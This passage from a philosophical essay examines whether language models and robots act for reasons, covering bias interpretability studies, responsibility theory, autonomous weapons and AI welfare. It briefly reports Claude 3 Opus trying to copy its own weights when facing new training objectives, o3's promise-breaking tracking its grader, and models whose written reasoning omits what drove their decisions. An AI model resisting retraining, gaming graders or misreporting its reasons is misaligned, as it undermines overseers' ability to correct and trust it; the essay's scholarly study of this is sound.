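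The further training is not always reinforcement learning. Meta trained the chat version of Llama 2 partly with rewards based on people's preferences. Qwen2's developers adjusted the weights directly to favour the better of two answers, although a reward model chose some of the pairs. Half of the models in Liga and colleagues' study had no such training, and their moral answers depended on much the same heads. These comparisons therefore don't isolate the effect of rewards. To do that, researchers would have to track the same states through a single reinforcement learning run, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3's sensitivity to its grader.

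The order of events matters for Dretske's account. His bird could detect red pellets before it learned to peck at them. If predicting text gives a model a state that correlates with harm, and later training connects this state to refusing because of the correlation, the model's refusals meet his conditions. Robot B's training had to produce both a person detector and a use for it, whereas a language model may already have a harm detector when the later training begins. But that training can also connect refusing to words like "strangle", and the model may end up with both connections.

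### Representing an applicant's group

The lender never received an applicant's ethnic group and had no internal state that represented it, but language models that screen job applicants can detect race and gender from details such as a name. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models real résumés, changed only the signs of race or gender, and told the models not to discriminate. In a simple setting, the models selected the groups for interviews at almost the same rate. When the researchers added a description of the company, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men.

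To find out whether the models' representations of race and gender caused the gaps, Karvonen and Marks edited those representations in the open models. They found a direction u for each attribute in a separate set of artificial examples, and moved every candidate to the midpoint b between the two groups:

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u$$

Here v is the model's activity, and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far that activity lies along the direction u. If one group averages 3 along u and the other averages 1, every candidate ends up at 2. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5.

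The edit also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges included Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly White. The edit came from examples that didn't mention colleges, so the models had apparently inferred race from the college and represented it much as they would when inferring it from a name. The lender's postcode term could produce a gap without any intermediate representation of race.

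Removing names from résumés does not stop models from inferring ethnicity and gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 4,100 résumés without names for the Singapore context. Models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke and gender from hobbies and activities, and their decisions favoured résumés that suggested a Chinese or Caucasian man. The representation of race that matters may also depend on the task. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that editing race representations in earlier work by Nguyen and Tan reduced bias but generalised poorly to other tasks, while its own method did generalise.

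A person's group can also influence a model's decision indirectly, by changing how competent the person seems to the model. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for a user's expertise by contrasting statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with statements by beginners. Pushing the smallest of three models along this direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 50% to 75%, and pushing it the other way lowered the share to 25%. Mentioning a user's race, gender or income also shifted the model's position along this direction. The complexity of the answers differed with income but hardly with race or gender, so testing only for complexity would have missed most of the effect.

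### Ignoring a group and representing unfairness

A model can also represent which group a person belongs to and still make nearly the same decisions for each group. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically White or typically Black. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The average difference between its internal representations of the two groups grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last.

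To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added a scaled version of it to the model's activity. Steering approved applications with White names towards the pattern for Black names turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Steering approved applications with Black names towards the pattern for White names had little effect. In Qwen2.5, by contrast, decisions about applicants with Black names were easier to change. Nobody could have predicted these asymmetries from the approval rates.

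The pushes were up to 40 times as large as the natural difference, so they show how the information could affect decisions, but not how it does in an ordinary application. As a check, Tripathy and Buckmann used differences between names from the same group, which changed far fewer decisions. But those differences were smaller, so multiplying them gave weaker pushes. A push of equal size in a random direction would have been a better comparison. A search for individual features that represented race found none, either because the representation is spread across many features or because the list of features was too short.

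Tripathy and Buckmann describe the model as suppressing what it represents about race. This description fits the numbers but doesn't explain why the model does so. One loan officer may disregard an applicant's race because using it would be unfair, another because the rules forbid it, and a third because it never seems relevant to her. All three represent the applicant's race and ignore it, but only the first acts for the sake of fairness.

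| | Represents the group | Group affects decisions | Represents a decision as unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original lender | No | Slightly, through postcode | No |
| Open models in Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 on mortgages | Yes | Hardly at all | Not tested |

The untested column matters most for whether a model acts for the sake of fairness. Researchers could use Yu and colleagues' fairness direction to fill it in, by checking whether that direction becomes active when a model is about to treat two equally qualified applicants differently, and whether removing it creates a gap in Gemma's approvals. If removing it made no difference, Gemma's equal treatment would look more like the lender's small postcode weight, which came from training but no longer depends on anything about fairness.

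### Written and internal reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit factors that affect the answer. Karvonen and Marks searched the written justifications of three models whose interview rates differed by race or gender, and found no mention of either. They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, whose written reasoning Anthropic had trained by reinforcement learning. In a setting where its interview rates differed by 10 to 11 points, its decision changed with the candidate's group on 63 résumés, and its reasoning mentioned the group in none of them.

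That study did not examine Claude's internal states, but we can still infer something about them from its result. If changing only the résumé's indication of an applicant's group changes the decision, something inside the model must vary with that indication. In the open models, the editing experiments locate some of what varies. A model's representation of the group can therefore influence its decision even when its written reasoning doesn't mention the group.

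Models differ in how much they leave out when explaining their decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automatically searched for influences that models did not mention when making decisions about jobs, loans and university places. In hiring, it found unmentioned gender bias in five of seven models, always in favour of women, and unmentioned racial bias in five. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographic factors most openly, and its only unmentioned biases in hiring concerned race.

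However, the written reasoning can affect the decision. When Karvonen and Marks asked models to reason before deciding, the racial gap that the company description had caused disappeared, but it returned when the models could accept only the top 10%. Tan and colleagues found that asking for explanations may make bias worse. When written reasoning helps produce a decision, it is as much a candidate for carrying the model's reasons as any internal state. Testing whether it affects a given decision requires an experiment, such as changing the text and seeing whether the decision changes.

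An unmentioned influence also need not be a reason. The shoppers who preferred the item on the right didn't count its position in its favour. Fuentes and Mueller's results suggest that a candidate's group can raise a model's estimate of the candidate's competence. If the model then writes that it chose the candidate for being competent, competence may be the consideration that guided the decision, while the group only helps explain why the estimate was too high. If the group instead affects the decision directly, it is more like the manager's unacknowledged rivalry. Editing the model's representation of the group while holding its estimate of competence fixed would distinguish the two cases.

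## Responsibility and moral status

If a language model rejects an applicant, she loses the job whether her group was the model's reason or only lowered the model's estimate of her competence. The difference matters more for deciding who is to blame for such decisions, whether machines should make them, and whether a system that acts for reasons has interests of its own.

### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

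The best-known theory that ties responsibility to reasons comes from Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*. On their account, someone is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it, which they call the *mechanism*, is the person's own and responds to reasons in the right way. To see whether it responds to reasons, we hold the mechanism fixed and consider situations in which there is a sufficient reason to do something else. Let W be the set of those situations, R(w) mean that the agent recognises the reason in situation w, and A(w) mean that the agent acts on it. Then

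$$\text{strong: } \forall w \in W\,[R(w) \wedge A(w)], \qquad \text{weak: } \exists w \in W\,[R(w) \wedge A(w)]$$

Strong responsiveness requires recognition and action in every such situation, and weak responsiveness requires them in at least one.

*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains why neither strong nor weak responsiveness is the right test of responsibility. A shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist, but steals anyway, is not strongly responsive, yet he is surely responsible. A second shoplifter can't resist stealing unless a teenager in the café next door is reading a certain novel, which he would see as a reason not to steal. He is weakly responsive, but this odd exception hardly makes him responsible.

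Fischer and Ravizza therefore propose *moderate* responsiveness, which sets a higher standard for recognizing reasons than for reacting to them. The agent's recognition must follow a pattern that an outsider could understand and that is at least minimally grounded in reality. For example, someone who accepts one reason as sufficient should see that a stronger reason is sufficient too. An imaginary interviewer could check for this pattern by asking the agent about many cases. For reaction, one situation in which the agent acts on the reason is enough, because Fischer and Ravizza think that a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any.

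Robot A slows down when a person is standing on taped floor, so in at least one situation it does what there is sufficient reason to do. If recognising a reason just meant responding to something that accompanies it, A would be weakly responsive to people. It would still fail the moderate test, because its response to people makes sense only once one knows about the tape. Robot B recognises people but not how reasons compare. It slows for one person behind a barrier, who is in no danger, and drives a smoking battery past a row of workers. The robot that weighed three options does better, though only about collision risk. If a 20% chance of a collision is enough to make it give up full speed, so is a 60% chance. Tracking is therefore not enough for moderate responsiveness, and it is hard to see how a policy could have the required pattern of recognition without representing anything.

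The claim about reaction looks doubtful for trained networks. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) uses the case of psychopaths to argue that recognition and reaction each divide into at least two systems, so that a person might react to some kinds of reason and not others. The language model that Barzdukas and colleagues trained to imitate two characters is a clearer example, because its reactions to questions with one label did not predict its reactions to the same questions with the other label. Anyone applying the theory to networks would need to test reaction as widely as recognition. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) hold that people's responsiveness to reasons is a matter of degree, and the same might be true of networks.

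The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which poses a difficulty for anything that engineers have trained. Derk Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer thinks people can still be responsible if someone deliberately designed them at the start of life, but not if someone directly manipulates them at the time of action. Training that ends before a model's release looks more like initial design, and steering a model's activity looks like direct manipulation. Sripada, by contrast, thinks that a reward function fixed in advance already rules out responsibility.

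### Whether language models respond to reasons

Sekatskaya's *Against Coercion* (November 2026) claims that current language models arguably already show some responsiveness to reasons, and that weak responsiveness is enough. Her main evidence is that developers tell models to be helpful, honest and harmless, aims that often conflict. She compares the models to someone assessing a friend's mediocre novel. No fixed rule settles what to say, so a model has to weigh the considerations in each case. She also cites experiments in which Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, tried to copy its own weights elsewhere. It tried to do so in 35% to 80% of trials in one setting that involved new training objectives, and in 0.5% of trials without information about those objectives.

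Sekatskaya takes her standard from Fischer and Ravizza, who later rejected it as too weak for responsibility. She can still use it as one of five criteria for agency, because she doesn't claim that it makes a model blameworthy. But the shoplifter with his one exception meets it too, so meeting it doesn't establish much. She also argues that training on people's preferences teaches models to find shortcuts to approval, which suggests another explanation for her first piece of evidence. A tactful review might be a response to what users like rather than to honesty or kindness.

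Other experiments support her claim better. Whether the late snapshot of o3 broke its promise depended heavily on what it had learned about its grader, so it clearly reacted to a consideration, though not a moral one. Zhao and colleagues' work on refusals also suggests a counterpart to the distinction between recognising and reacting. A model that complies with a request its activity marks as harmful somewhat resembles the weak-willed shoplifter. A model can also react when its activity marks a request as harmless, as when it refuses to explain how to "strangle options".

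Some current models can reasonably be said to respond to some reasons. Whether any model is moderately responsive to moral reasons is a separate question, and an interview alone could not settle it, because the theory requires the answers to come from the mechanism that produces the action. A model could give excellent answers about fairness while something else determined whom it hired. Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning, for example, never mentioned a candidate's group, even where the group changed its decision.

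In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that language models respond to reasons at all. He argues that responsibility requires states that are about something *for the agent*, and the ability to take one's actions as one's own. A thermometer that reads 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading is a malfunction, not a mistake. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models. They compute a probability for each possible next token and then pick one partly at random, and he does not count random selection as choice.

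Keshet is right about randomness, but few people who credit models with reasons do so because their outputs vary. He describes training as only learning to predict human text, which leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model's own writing is scored. The thermometer example is also weaker than it seems, because on Dretske's and Millikan's accounts a state can get its content from learning or selection, without an interpreter. Keshet's point about ownership is stronger. None of the experiments on harmfulness, race or graders tested whether a model takes its actions as its own, and a system could act for a reason without being able to answer for what it did.

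### Weapons that cannot act for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. As Simpson (2024) describes their argument in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, deploying such weapons would be wrong even if they came to make moral decisions as well as humans do, because they can't act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

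Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier. He fights on the just side and spares civilians as the rules require, but he joined up because he likes following orders, and he never takes the harm he causes as a reason against anything. They think anyone who objects to sending him to war should also object to sending the weapon. On some theories, taking something as a reason is like having a belief about it, and on others it is having the consideration strike one as salient. Purves and colleagues hold that a machine can do neither.

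They allow that, despite their objection, a weapon might be justified if it made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do. They also accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to spare civilians faces an objection that an ordinary landmine does not, because only the first chooses whom to kill.

Some critics doubt that soldiers need to act for the right reasons. Just war theory traditionally requires a right intention from those who take a country to war, but theorists disagree about whether everyone who carries out their orders needs one too. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that real soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reason, whereas an autonomous weapon can't act for a wrong one. He concludes that the weapon is morally preferable to regular troops, and that only an ideal army would be preferable to the weapon.

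Young's conclusion depends on how bad it is to act for the wrong reasons. Suppose soldiers act for the right reason in 90% of their decisions and out of hatred in 10%, while the weapon acts for no reason at all. If each decision made for the right reason counts as +1 and each made out of hatred as −w, the soldiers' average is 0.9 − 0.1w. This is below the weapon's score of 0 only if w is greater than 9, meaning that acting out of hatred is more than nine times as bad as acting for the right reason is good. Someone who thinks hatred is less bad than that can agree with Young only if soldiers act out of hatred more often.

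Simpson calls the in-principle argument against deploying the weapons unsound. Useful weapons might also need to be more responsive to reasons than the argument suggests. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that a useful military robot would have to tell combatants from civilians, would sometimes get this wrong, and would therefore need to interpret people's blame and respond to it. The regress argument also weakens the case against machines. If people can act for a reason without representing it as a reason, a weapon's inability to represent reasons that way doesn't show that it can't act for them. Whether it can would then depend on the particular weapon. One that identified combatants by the colour of their jackets would be no better than Robot A, however few civilians it hit.

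Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later made a different objection in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. They argued that using these weapons disrespects the people they are sent to kill, because the weapons can't understand the value of human life. This objection could apply even to a weapon that represented every relevant fact about its target.

### A filter made of reasons

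Engineers could try to build the right reasons into an agent. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a way to do this in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, which has the same title as Markovits's article. In their example, a simple grid world, an agent carries a package across a narrow bridge as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, and the agent pushes anyone in its way off the bridge. It can also pull people out before they drown.

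A learned policy alone would pursue fast delivery. Baum and colleagues add a *reason theory*, which consists of rules and a ranking of the rules. In the example there are two:

$$\delta_1:\ B \to \text{wait}, \qquad \delta_2:\ D \to \text{rescue}, \qquad \delta_1 < \delta_2$$

B means that someone is on the bridge, D means that someone is drowning, and the ranking gives rescue priority. At each step, the program finds the rules whose conditions hold and drops any rule that conflicts with a higher-ranked one. If S* is the set of rules that remain, the actions it permits in situation s are

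$$\bigcap_{\delta \in S^{*}} T_1^{\,\mathrm{Conc}(\delta)}(s)$$

Here Conc(δ) is what rule δ requires the agent to do, and T₁ contains every action that could be the first step in doing it. The learned policy then chooses among the permitted actions. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of filter a *shield*.

The program can also learn its reasons. Suppose it has both rules but no ranking, and one person is drowning while another blocks the bridge. The program can't wait and begin the rescue in the same step, so it chooses an obligation at random. If it chooses waiting, a *moral judge*, who can be a person or another program, tells it that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The program then ranks rescue above waiting, and next time it rules out any step that doesn't begin the rescue.

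When this agent turns back to save someone, the drowning guides the combined system. The system has an explicit state that stands for the drowning, can be wrong about it and changes what the agent does, so it meets the conditions of the representation argument. It also has something close to a representation of the drowning *as* a reason. Cummins's chess program only executed its instruction about the queen, but this program compares its rules, detects conflicts between them and revises their order. The learned policy may do none of this. It may contain only ways to deliver packages quickly, and without the filter it would push people off the bridge as before.

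Often the policy picks a permitted action, and the filter changes nothing. The agent then stays off an occupied bridge because another route is shorter, although the filter would have stopped it from crossing if the bridge had been the shorter route. This resembles Pete's habit of locking his door, except that here the safeguard and the habit belong to different parts of the system.

The system acquires the judge's reasons much as a pupil can acquire a teacher's, except that the system can't question them. A judge with Ron's convictions could teach it to rescue only people in yellow vests. Baum and colleagues distinguish actions that the agent's own reasons favour from actions that the actual reasons favour, and with a bad judge these would differ.

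Their design also takes for granted much of what makes acting for a reason difficult, because designers supply the labels for morally relevant facts and the list of steps that count as waiting or rescuing. If the program that produces the label "someone is on the bridge" actually detects tape, the design has the same problem as Robot A, despite the label. With only these two labels, the ranking also treats one person on the bridge the same as five. The 2024 paper sets out the design but does not test it.

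### Agency as a route to moral status

A system that acts for reasons might also matter morally for its own sake, which philosophers express by calling it a *moral patient*. (A moral *agent* has duties to others, and a moral patient is one to whom others have duties.) Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be moral patients by about 2035. One route is through consciousness. The other is through *robust agency*, which they divide into three levels:

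1. *Intentional agency* is setting and pursuing goals through beliefs, desires and intentions, which represent what is the case, what ought to be the case and what to do.
2. *Reflective agency* adds the ability to endorse or reject one's own beliefs, desires and intentions.
3. *Rational agency* adds the ability to assess whether they are justified and to adopt principles of conduct.

An intentional agent has desires. On one common theory of welfare, satisfying those desires makes the agent's life go better, whether or not it feels anything. Some philosophers use this theory to explain how people can be harmed after death. Reflection makes an agent's desires its own in a further sense and allows it to have desires about its relationships with others. Rational agents can make agreements with each other, and in the Kantian tradition they are owed respect as well as compassion.

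How far up these levels a system gets by acting for a reason depends on what acting for a reason requires.

| If acting for a reason requires only | Then a system that does so has |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the consideration, as in Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition | None of the three levels, since a thermostat might qualify |
| A representation that helps produce the act | Part of intentional agency, because it needs no desire |
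| Predicting outcomes and evaluating them | Intentional agency, if the predictions and evaluations amount to beliefs and desires |
| Reflecting on one's reasons and revising them, as in Dung's second condition | Reflective agency and much of rational agency |
| Recognising a consideration as a reason and acting because of it, as Korsgaard demands | Much of rational agency |

The less it takes to act for a reason, the less acting for a reason supports a claim to moral status. Robot B may slow because a person is ahead, but it has no state that represents how things ought to be, so it has no desire that could be frustrated. If a claim to moral status rests on having desires, it does not depend on whether the system's reasons are good, so a robot that truly wanted only points would have as strong a claim as one that wanted to keep people safe.

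Some philosophers think that agency without consciousness is not enough for moral status. On one version of this view, an unconscious system could have desires, but it wouldn't matter to anyone, including the system, whether they were satisfied. On another, it couldn't have desires at all, because believing and wanting have to feel like something. If the second version is right, unconscious machines lack even the most basic kind of agency, and any account of acting for reasons that requires real beliefs and desires would exclude them.

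Long and colleagues leave this open and recommend estimating probabilities, a method they illustrate for consciousness. If there is a 30–50% chance that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and a 30–50% chance that a given system is conscious if so, the overall chance that it is conscious is 9–25%. The same method would work for agency, multiplying the chance that robust agency is enough for moral status by the chance that the system has robust agency. They think mistakes in either direction could do serious harm, so even a modest probability is a reason for AI companies to start assessing their systems.

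### Testing for moral competence

Most people who rely on a language model's moral judgement care less about its moral status than about whether its good answers are based on good reasons. In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) distinguish *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works, the researchers think competence would probably be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale. Such evidence would matter in deciding whether to let a model choose who gets an organ transplant.

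Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing models for moral competence. The first is the *facsimile problem*, in which a model may reproduce the look of moral reasoning without the competence behind it. The second is that moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, some of them not moral. The third is that people across the world disagree about morality, so a model that they all use needs a new kind of standard. Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial tests, designed to expose imitation, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive signs of competence. In the transplant case, testers could change a patient's medical need while leaving the wording almost the same, then change the wording while leaving the need alone. A competent model's choice should respond to the change in need but not to the change in wording.

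Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, score models on five abilities: identifying morally relevant features, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and noticing when information is missing. They criticise earlier tests for pointing out the relevant features in advance. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found that adding irrelevant material to cases changed how many relevant features eight models listed, but that the content of their lists stayed much the same, and it draws an optimistic conclusion. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) argues instead that AI agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. Part of the disagreement is about what "moral competence" means. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) denies that current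 models have it if the term includes motivation and concern for others.

Listing the right features is evidence that a model recognises reasons, in Fischer and Ravizza's terms, but not that it reacts to them. A model could list medical need first and still choose organ recipients by postcode. To test whether need affects the choice, researchers would have to change the model's internal representation of a patient's need without changing the case itself, and see whether the model chooses a different patient.
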